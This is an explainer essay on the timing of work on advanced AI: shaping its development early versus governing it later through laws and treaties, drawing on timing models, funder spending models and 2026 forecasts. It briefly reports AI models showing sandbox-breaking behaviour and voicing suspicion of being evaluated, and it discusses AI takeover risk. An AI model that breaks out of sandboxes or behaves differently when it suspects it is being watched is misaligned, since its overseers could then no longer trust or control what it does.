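# When to act on advanced AI: shaping its development early or governing it later

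## The choice between shaping AI early and governing it later

People who want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out well for the world disagree about when effort does the most good. One approach is to shape the technology early, by influencing how engineers build it and what kind of organisation builds it. The other is to invest in democratic institutions, laws and international agreements to govern AI later, when people know more about what AI systems can do and what harm they cause. Philanthropic funders, policy researchers and governments all face this choice, because they cannot use the same money and staff for both.

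One early choice is how to train an AI system. The leading systems of 2026 first learn from a vast quantity of human writing, a stage called pretraining, and are then trained further toward the behaviour their developers want. A developer could instead train a system from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that this choice matters for safety. It argues that a system pretrained on human text already has a deep grasp of human values, so training it to act on them is relatively easy, while the game-player would have far less to build on. The argument is plausible, but the note offers no experiment to support it. Ownership is another early choice. The founders of an AI company decide in its first years whether investors, a charity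 or a government will appoint the board, and everyone who later invests on those terms has a reason to resist changing them.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of acting late. The United States used the first bombs in 1945, but governments did not open the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature until 1968, by which time five countries had tested bombs. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) considers a similar arrangement for AI, under which states would stop the most dangerous systems from spreading and agree on norms for their use.

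### The main terms

Most of the argument is about leverage, meaning how much a given unit of effort changes the expected outcome, assuming a particular situation or date. Leverage doesn't include how likely that situation is, so this has to be accounted for separately. For example, Forethought roughly estimates that a future in which humans avoid an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automatic around 2035 than if this happens by 2027. At the upper figure, a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to cut it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. If the researcher also thinks the 2027 case is half as likely as the 2035 case, the required cut doubles to 3 points.

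Early effort can shape AI's technical trajectory or its development model. The technical trajectory is the sequence of methods, architectures (the basic designs of AI systems) and training practices that people use to build AI. The development model is who builds advanced AI and on what terms, including ownership, the number of competing projects, openness and the role of the state. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, similarly separates technical questions from questions about which actors will deploy advanced AI first. It lists ten routes that researchers have proposed toward advanced AI, including computer emulation of human brains and competition between algorithms in imitation of evolution. Scaling, which means running existing methods with more computing power and data, is the route that has drawn the most attention in recent years. Later governance uses laws,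 democratic institutions and international agreements to act on AI once its capabilities and risks are clearer.

Early effort has lasting value only if its effects survive. An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. The opposite is wash-out, in which later events eventually erase all of an action's effects. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that some events this century could have effects that never wash out. It treats lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, as an extreme form of path dependence. Lock-in does not require society to stop changing. If either the United States or China became the single dominant power after superintelligence arrived, its system of government might change many times over the following centuries, yet which country won could still affect how good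 the long-run future was.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of it. Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is the speed at which AI improves once it does most of AI research itself, though writers measure it over different periods. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure from the first AI of roughly human level to AI that far exceeds people in almost every area. A report on takeoff speeds from the funder Open Philanthropy mainly covers the period before that, from AI that is below human level but already hugely influential to AGI.

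AI timelines and takeoff speed are probably linked. Several feedback loops could speed up AI progress, and Forethought expects the fast one, in which AI improves its own software, to become automatic before the slower ones that run through chip design and chip factories. The earlier AGI arrives, therefore, the faster takeoff would tend to be. This affects later governance because a slow takeoff gives institutions more warning before they need to solve a problem, and probably some help from AI in solving it.

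### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem of timing is older than the debate about AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that society can still control a technology while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

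People who favour shaping AI early argue that a mature technology is hard to change, while those who favour governing it later argue that a young technology's effects are unknown. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord calls this ignorance nearsightedness and argues that, because we see distant problems poorly, specific work on them now may go to the wrong problem or the wrong remedy.

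Both claims can be true, and which matters more depends on the size of each effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has a 30% chance of choosing the right rule today and would have a 90% chance in ten years. If passing the rule later takes ten times the political effort, one unit of effort yields 0.3 expected successes now and 0.09 later, so acting now is more than three times as effective. If it takes only twice the effort, one unit yields 0.45 later, so waiting is better. Collingridge's dilemma does not establish which of these cases AI resembles.

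Collingridge argued that controlling a technology gets more expensive as it becomes entrenched, meaning that society has adjusted to it so thoroughly that changing it is slow and costly. In Genus and Stirling's account, competition makes this worse because rival firms or states race to perfect the same design and stop exploring alternatives. Experts with a stake in the technology also make it worse when they dogmatically shield it from criticism. Collingridge studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle, and found that long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure all made mistakes expensive to undo.

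AI only partly fits this list. Its data centres are large, costly and specialised. But the models that run in them are software that developers replace every few months, so a bad model may be much easier to withdraw than a bad reactor. The customers, businesses and armed forces that come to depend on such models would be harder to move to alternatives.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He recommended choices with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves wrong, and he wanted societies to keep several technical options open. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) discusses this side of his work and argues that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions, so deliberate regulation can ease it. Genus and Stirling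 note that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but gave no method for identifying them or for making sure that powerful interests listened to them.

Writers on AI have restated the dilemma many times, and some have made it harsher. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that if regulation comes late, the technology will already be in the hands of actors less willing and less able to accept rules. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that when harms cascade through a complex system, a late intervention may no longer work at all, even if it is well informed. In that case, the 90% in the invented example above would fall even as the cost rose.

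Governments may also learn less from waiting than they hope. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* (2026) that export controls, subsidies and investment screening in the name of national security distort what countries can learn from one another's regulation. If so, rivalry between states would weaken the main reason for delay.

There is also some reason to doubt that early control is easy. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a 600-page book on global AI governance, describes early action as easy but uncertain, and says delay brings clarity but makes action harder. That seems fair for an engineer choosing between two training methods, but less obviously so for a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that great powers have never submitted to monitoring as intrusive as the nuclear inspections that regional powers accept, and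 acting early does not remove that obstacle.

### Three meanings of "early"

"Early" can mean early in calendar time, early in the development of AI capabilities, or before some lock-in. People on different sides of the dispute often use different meanings without noticing.

In 2014, Ord planned mostly by calendar dates. A survey of experts had put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, so he recommended spending about a decade building up the field and choosing its direction, with most of the research on specific risks left for the decades after that. In 2026, Forethought instead based its scenarios on when AI becomes capable of fully automating AI research, and considered this happening by 2027, 2035 or 2045. If it happens by 2027, most of the time Ord set aside for research on specific risks would be lost.

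Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the date that matters is the point of no return, the day when people who want to reduce the risk lose the ability to do much about it. For governance, this is the moment after which a given law or agreement is no longer possible without unacceptable sacrifices. It could come years before any dramatic event. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to any slowdown becomes too strong to overcome. In another, AI that is good at little except persuasion makes politics so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo also allows that people might lose their influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

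Two people can agree on every date and still disagree about whether a treaty counts as early action, because they measure it against different things. A treaty that governments sign in 2032 would be late by the calendar, since the current style of AI began its rapid rise two decades before. It would be early by capability if AI research becomes fully automatic only in 2045, and late if that happened in 2028. In either case, it could be too late by Kokotajlo's point of no return if the companies that oppose it had become too powerful by 2030.

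The important decisions about AI may also be spread over a long period. A post on the blog Multiplier proposes estimating when they will be made as a range of dates rather than a single deadline. It takes its figures from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts imply about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031, but who places about 40% of the importance of all decisions after 2036. These are one person's rough judgements, but they show how many important decisions could remain after a date that looks late on a capability timeline. The post adds that some important decisions have probably already been made.

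### Where AI stood in December 2026

In November 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest AI models open to the public. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it solved two open problems in theoretical physics, including a calculation about black holes that had been too laborious to finish in 2003. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes more than 1,000 copies building a working prototype of a computer operating system together in eight days. Another team of 1,000 took 30 hours to turn a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Claude Mythos 5.2, a version with looser safeguards for approved organisations, found 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a test. Both versions were more likely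 than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Some early choices have therefore already been made. Developers settled on pretraining with human text, and private companies lead the field. An effort that begins now can change these choices but is too late to influence how they were first made. Other choices lie ahead, including how far to let AI do AI research without human direction. Some of those could still count as early in Kokotajlo's sense of the word.

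### How the two approaches can support each other

Shaping AI early can make it easier to govern later. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say which international regime for AI is most feasible: a non-proliferation agreement, a system of verified limits on development, or a monopoly under international control. They argue that several steps governments could take today would help under all three. A company's decision about who can access a model also affects how easily later laws can be enforced. If users reach a powerful model only through the company's own servers, a later law can require the company to refuse certain requests or switch the model off. Once people have their own copies, the same law has to be enforced against each of them.

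Later governance may also need an early start for a more practical reason. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, notes that some work, perhaps including international agreements, succeeds only after many steps in sequence. If an agreement needs ten years of meetings, technical work on verification, and ratification, people who want it in force by 2040 have to begin by 2030, regardless of what they expect to learn in the meantime.

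## How the value of work depends on when it is done

An hour of work on AI safety or AI law can be worth much more at one time than at another. People understand a problem better as it gets closer, but early work has more time to build on itself, and fewer other people are doing it. In a 2014 essay, Ord distinguishes five such effects. He was writing about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and AI was his main example.

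### Ord's five factors

Nearsightedness is the only one of the five considerations that favours waiting. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that AI was not the largest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that policy work would have achieved more. She did nothing foolish, but the same ten years of work would have been worth more later, when she knew better what to do.

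Course setting means working out which direction a field should take and moving it there. This work is more valuable when done early, because a field wastes effort for as long as it heads the wrong way. Ord's example is a movement that trains many specialists for one risk when it should be developing people who could work on several.

Self-improvement is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, provided the gain needs little upkeep. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because the graduate uses it for longer. Ord also counts political influence and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse as self-improvement.

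Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money that earns a few per cent a year above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can compound faster, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred extra hours later. Growth slows once the people easiest to interest have joined, and a movement that grows too quickly may lose its original values or fall apart.

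Serial depth is the number of steps that people must complete one after another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and treaty-making also has steps that must be done in order. Ord was least certain about this factor. The business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, so serial depth is a weak reason to begin decades early.

Ord guessed at the size of these effects without data. He thought specific research in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. If both guesses use the same baseline, an hour of growth work in 2014 would be worth at least a hundred hours of specific research.

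Both guesses assume a long wait. The survey's median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, so Ord assumed that most of the risk was still 25 to 35 years away. A tenfold gain from growth is plausible over that period, since a resource that grows 10% a year multiplies by almost 11 in 25 years.

For the first decade, Ord recommended field-building, which meant building up general-purpose resources such as money, advocates and political influence, because people can later direct these at whatever turns out to matter. The same reasoning supports investing early in the institutions that would govern AI later. A competent regulator is useful under many laws, while a detailed rule written for one type of AI system may be useless if developers switch to another.

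Ord allowed some exceptions. Early research can show whether a risk is real, give the subject academic respectability, or keep a movement from losing interest. The philosopher Will MacAskill attended seminars in 2012 and 2013 for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he was impressed in retrospect by the impact of early foundational work on misalignment, the problem of AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. This looks like evidence against Ord's low estimate for early research, but Ord could reply that the book mattered because it drew people into the field, which he would count as growth. That reply is fair, though it makes his theory hard to test, because he could describe almost any successful early research the same way.

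In 2026 a moderator brought the essay up again on a forum that had republished it from the Global Priorities Project, and asked readers whether people had allocated their effort well over the previous twelve years. One reader answered that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that it had several times depleted its best sources of growth. This is only one reader's opinion, but it is consistent with Ord's view that growth deserved more of the early effort.

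### Growth over ten years and over two

Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, funds much of the work on AI risk. Forethought estimates that the movement has grown by 10–25% a year. If a group puts 100 days of work into growing the movement instead of research, and the result compounds at those rates, it will have the equivalent of 260 to 930 days of work after ten years, but only 120 to 160 after two.

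A gain of 20–60% is easily lost over a two-year period if each recruit needs a year of training before doing anything useful. Nearsightedness also matters less over two years, since researchers can study systems that closely resemble the ones they are worried about. Most of Ord's case for postponing specific research therefore depends on having a decade or more.

Some political work is also more valuable if advanced AI arrives later. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who may later rise to positions with real influence over AI. This could be worthwhile if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045, but few of these candidates would have risen far if that happens in 2027.

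### When the date is uncertain

Ord's advice suits someone who knows roughly how long is left before advanced AI arrives. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out that uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for doing some specific work now, because only the people already working can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many more, including some who have not yet entered the field, will be able to prepare if it arrives late.

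He compared two scenarios, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years ("soon") or in 20 to 70 years ("later"). The value of a little extra work on either scenario is the chance that it occurs multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves the problem. Nobody knew how hard the problem was, even to within a factor of ten, so he assumed that each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. The gain from one extra unit of effort is then inversely proportional to the total. A researcher-year is worth ten times as much in a field that will do 1,000 researcher-years of work before the deadline as in one that will do 10,000.

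This gives a formula for the direct value of the work:

value of soon ÷ value of later = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each situation, n is how relevant today's work will be after allowing for nearsightedness, and r is the total effort people will have made by the time AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Although they thought AI was much less likely to come soon than later, their estimates imply that extra work on the case where it comes soon was about three times as valuable.

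The formula above assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do. Cotton-Barratt's growth model instead assumes that work leads others to do more, so someone who raises the work done so far by 1% also raises the eventual total by 1%. The same percentage increase is then equally useful whatever the date, and the comparison depends only on the ratio of the probabilities and how many times as much work people had already done on the later problem. The medians were 0.22 and 3, which multiply to 0.66, so work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models' results.

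The inputs are very weak, since only eight people estimated the probabilities and five estimated each of the other ratios. The direct-value formula gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every term and 153 with the highest. The formula is still useful because it shows why the more probable situation does not automatically deserve more work. Cotton-Barratt also suggested that people neglect early scenarios because they hate looking silly. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will almost certainly seem to have wasted that time, even if the decision was right.

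His 20-year period ends in 2035. Suppose AI is now as likely to arrive by then as in the following 50 years, which raises the probability ratio from 0.22 to 1. With his other medians unchanged, the direct-value formula gives 15 and the growth model gives 3, so preparing for early AI is now better under both. Under the growth model, it would be better at any probability ratio above one third. The other ratios have surely changed too, since many more people work on AI safety now than in 2015.

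### How quickly a funder should spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how much to spend now and how much to save. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder buys research, buys influence over how companies and governments develop AI, or saves and earns a return.

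Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness increases, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The model weights the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, and a computer then searches for the best spending plan.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases 35%. They put the actual rate at no more than 3%. Their best plans for 2022–2030 depended on the median date for AGI and on how hard it was to make AGI safe:

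| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% a year | about 30% | about 35% |
| 2040 | about 18% | about 12% | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 15% | about 10% | about 5–6.5% |

If safety is hard, that favors saving when AGI is far away and spending now when it is close. The S-shaped curve relating spending to the chance of success probably explains this. When safety is hard, modest spending now barely raises the chance of success, so a funder does better to save for a larger effort, unless AGI is so close that there is no time to save.

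The assumptions about influence are especially relevant to early attempts to shape AI. Cook guessed that influence decays by about 25% a year because the developers that funders have influenced may fall behind and new competitors may appear. At that rate, influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, and only about 8% of today's influence would remain after ten years. Cook also guessed that a given amount of influence would eventually cost 50 times as much as in 2015. Funders therefore have to weigh how much influence they would lose by buying it early against how much more they would pay by waiting.

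Ord treated political influence as a durable improvement that needs little upkeep. Cook disagrees, and the difference matters a great deal here, but neither gives much evidence. Cook's 90% range for the decay rate implies that influence has a half-life of between three months and almost five years. A law that creates a permanent agency may also last far longer than a friendly relationship with an executive, but the model combines both kinds of influence in one number.

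Cook and Corlouer also looked at what happens if a clear warning arrives shortly before AGI. In one version, the funder gets six months' notice and spends 10% of the money in that time, which makes the expected chance of success 36% higher than with no warning. With a year's notice and 20% of the money spent, it is 56% higher. Surprisingly, the possibility of a warning also raised the best rate of spending before the warning arrives.

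The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook said that some had received only about five minutes' thought. It handles research by outsiders poorly, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness, particularly for distant dates. Spending can't delay AGI in the model, although delay is one of the main things a law might achieve. The model also assumes that capital grows smoothly. In October 2022 Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion available to effective altruism, including Sam Bankman-Fried's estimated fortune of $17 billion. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. The risk of losing saved money is a further reason to spend earlier than the model recommends.

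### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's note of January 2026 adds something that the earlier models leave out, namely how good the future would be if the work succeeded. It distinguishes two ways to help:

- Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover, multiplied by the expected value of the future if there is no takeover.
- Trajectory impact is the improvement in the value of a future without a takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one.

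The value of preventing an AI takeover and the value of improving the future if there is no takeover (trajectory work) each depend on someone else solving the other problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 and 80% if it does so in 2045. A project that makes the surviving future 5% better has an expected benefit of 3% in the first case and 4% in the second. Preventing coups and protecting democratic institutions are trajectory work, which makes much of later governance trajectory work too. Many laws would also reduce the risk of takeover, and according to the note, real strategies often do both.

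Forethought describes three scenarios. In the first, AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027. One of today's leading American companies very probably leads, the world looks much as it did in early 2026, and there are no binding international agreements on the most powerful AI. People who work on AI safety have a lot of money but too little time to spend most of it. In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance of leading, and society has had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as that of 2026. In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and people concerned about safety have had 20 years to improve their understanding.

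If superintelligence arrives later, takeoff is slower and there are an extra 8 to 18 years of ordinary learning. But the world also spends more years exposed to engineered pandemics and great-power war before superintelligence could help prevent them, and an authoritarian government is more likely to control much of the future.

Two researchers, Mia and Will, tried to put numbers on this. They assumed that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance of reaching something close to the best possible outcome, and that four kinds of failure would prevent this. Each of them estimated the chance of avoiding every failure, given that there is no AI takeover and none of the failures higher in the list has happened:

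| Chance of avoiding failure (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Another global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Too few people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People settle on bad values or fail to bargain | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
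| All four multiplied together | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.157 / 0.042 |

Mia's reasoning about the first row shows why the middle date comes out best. In the 2027 case, she gave the United States an 85% chance of gaining a lead large enough to dominate every rival, and a 22% chance of a coup if it did, which together contribute about 19 percentage points of risk. She gave China only a 10% chance of such a lead, with about a 50% chance that power would then become extremely concentrated, which adds 5 points. In the 2045 case, the American route contributes about 2 points and the Chinese route 25.

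Forethought uses these products to estimate that the value of the future is 30–50% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55–90% higher than in the 2045 one. The second range is wrong because Forethought reports Mia's 2045 product as 0.14, when her four estimates multiply to 0.157. Correcting this narrows that range to roughly 60–75%.

The larger problem is that several of the numbers are what the researchers call "illegible guesses". They say that the same exercise on a different day could easily have put the 2027 scenario on top. In the 2027 case, Mia's estimate of the value of the future is about four to five times Will's, because they disagree about how many people have good enough values. That gap is much bigger than any difference either of them found between dates. Readers who don't expect American leadership to produce a better future than Chinese leadership would not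 have the main reason for rating 2045 lower.

The note's advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may be able to cut takeover risk much more in the 2027 scenario, because far fewer people will have time to help and training newcomers will take too long. This larger reduction may make up for the less valuable future. Forethought recommends that funders give more weight to dates near 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. A slower transition might also let funders hire large numbers of AI workers under human control.

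For trajectory work, Forethought tentatively prefers to focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives more than ten years from now, when it thinks a takeover is less likely. However, AI built later may lack the possible safety advantage of pretraining on human text. Forethought is also unsure whether people could improve the future as much in these scenarios. Many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and would find it harder to influence a government project or a Chinese one. A governance programme that relies on current relationships could therefore lose much of its leverage in the same scenarios where it has time to mature. Programmes that train officials or build expertise in several countries are less exposed to this risk.

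### Leaving tasks to later AI

Ord noted in 2014 that later researchers might have better tools. In 2026 the most important tool is AI itself, and it may make some tasks so much easier later that there is little point in starting them now.

One can extend this argument to conclude that people should work only on alignment. On this view, misaligned superintelligent AI would take over, making preparation for other problems useless, while aligned superintelligent AI could solve those problems better than people can. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this reasoning for some tasks, such as the manual search for new drugs. A team that begins a twelve-year search four years before an AI can finish it in a month saves almost no time. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people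 to develop expertise in it now.

One objection to always leaving problems for later AI to solve is that some arrive before AI can solve them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. If it succeeded, the group would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use that system to restore the balance of power. AI might also damage public debate before it was good enough to help repair the damage.

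Other problems have solutions that are available only for a limited time. Countries are already forming norms on autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last big space agreement has stayed in force for almost 60 years with little change, so one made now could still apply when superintelligence arrives. Staff at AI companies can currently influence their employers by threatening to leave, but they will lose most of that power once AI can do their research.

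AI may not be able to shorten delays caused by human institutions. Negotiators may need years to agree on a treaty, and politicians usually serve for fixed terms. If superintelligence appears a year after an election, the winners will probably decide how to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore see the choice of leaders as something to influence before superintelligence arrives.

People will accept some agreements only while they don't know who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have some chance of reaching superintelligence first. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything might prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first part of an enormous fortune is worth more to it than the last. If the value of a share is its square root, for example, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.20. The likely winner may also gain from a deal. With an 80% chance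 of everything, it would value the gamble at 0.80 and a guaranteed 80% share at 0.89. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because the winner would also be in the best position to break it.

Even when it makes sense to leave a task to AI, people can prepare to use its help well. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting data so that AI becomes useful for a particular problem sooner, and changing procurement rules so that civil servants can use the best models. They argue that getting useful help even a few months earlier could be extremely valuable during very rapid progress. Developers' decisions about how AI should behave also matter, since an AI adviser that flatters a politician would be worse than one that challenges bad plans.

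All of this assumes a period when AI can do the work but people are still in control. Forethought expects that period to be short in its 2027 scenario and longer in the others. Bostrom (2026) finds that a brief pause before full deployment is best under many of his assumptions, and such a pause would extend the period. Someone who expects AI research to be automated very soon can't count on AI labour for a problem that needs a year of real-world testing, whether the solution is a new regulator or a new safety technique.

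### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts now differ enough to change what people should do. On 5 November 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, measured by scores on well-specified tests, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. As Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains, Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, saying that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the central finding.

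The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, changed its views within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

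A panel run by a different organisation gave much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as commercially available AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a median date of 2050, which makes the overall chance by 2039 about 20%. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave a median date of 2047.

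Different definitions explain only part of this gap. A superhuman AI researcher could exist before AI was cheap and good in every office job, but automating all white-collar work is close to what the panel was asked about. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report, which explains some of the rest.

The evidence about timelines is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than prominent forecasts implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He made little use of data from Anthropic, which had published less detail than OpenAI. The strongest evidence for very short timelines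 therefore comes from Anthropic, while OpenAI and Google supply much of the evidence against them.

Past forecasts give some reason to move the panel's dates earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. However, accuracy over 18 months doesn't guarantee accuracy about the full automation of research.

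In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass without one.

The disagreement affects which grants a funder should prefer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant for urgent safety work yields 3 units of benefit if AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027 and 1 unit otherwise, while the same amount spent on training regulators yields nothing in the 2027 case and 2 units otherwise. The two grants are equally good if the chance of the 2027 case is 25%. Urgent work is better by 1.8 units to 1.2 if the chance is 40%, and training regulators is better by 1.9 to 1.1 if it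 is 5%. Current forecasts fall both above and below 25%, and with diminishing returns a large funder would have reason to pay for some of each.

The forecasts are also unstable. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little change and somewhat greater confidence. Even their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the amount of AI-driven acceleration they inferred from METR's report three months later.

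A funder can redirect a six-month research grant whenever forecasts about advanced AI change. Training a generation of officials or negotiating a treaty takes much longer, and most of the money is wasted if the funder stops after an alarming forecast and starts again after a reassuring one. Funders of this slower work need to decide in advance how much evidence would make them abandon it.

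## Why early choices between technologies can persist

Early work on AI achieves little if later events undo it. The best-developed reason to expect an early choice of technology to last is increasing returns, meaning that each person who adopts a technology makes it more attractive to the next. Engineers learn from the versions in use and build better ones, and users may also benefit directly from one another. *Path Dependence*, an overview on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more useful to a company when more of the connecting lines use it.

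Other technologies have diminishing returns. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a page about the economist who did most to develop the theory, gives the example of hydropower in Norway, which has a limited number of good sites for dams. Once engineers have used the best sites, hydropower gets more expensive, so some buyers turn to oil, and hydropower and oil share the market. Early luck has little effect on their shares.

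### How a small lead can decide the winner

Arthur (1983) built a simple model of increasing returns in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and later published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Users choose between them one at a time, as their old machines wear out, so the order is effectively random. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also cares how many people have already adopted each one.

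In a simple example, users initially value their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adoption adds 0.2 to a technology's value. Once A is 10 adopters ahead, its popularity makes up for the difference of 2, so even people who naturally prefer B value the two equally. If they choose the leader when the values are equal, every later user picks A. The lead needed is the preference gap divided by the gain per adoption.

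Before that point, A's lead goes up or down by one with each user, like a gambler's winnings from tossing a coin. If T is the lead that settles the contest, the chance that A wins is:

(T + A's current lead) ÷ 2T

When T is 10, one extra adopter of A raises its chance from 50% to 55%. If each adoption added only 0.02 to a technology's value, T would be 100 and the extra adopter would raise the chance to 50.5%. Small events therefore matter most when each adoption adds a lot of value.

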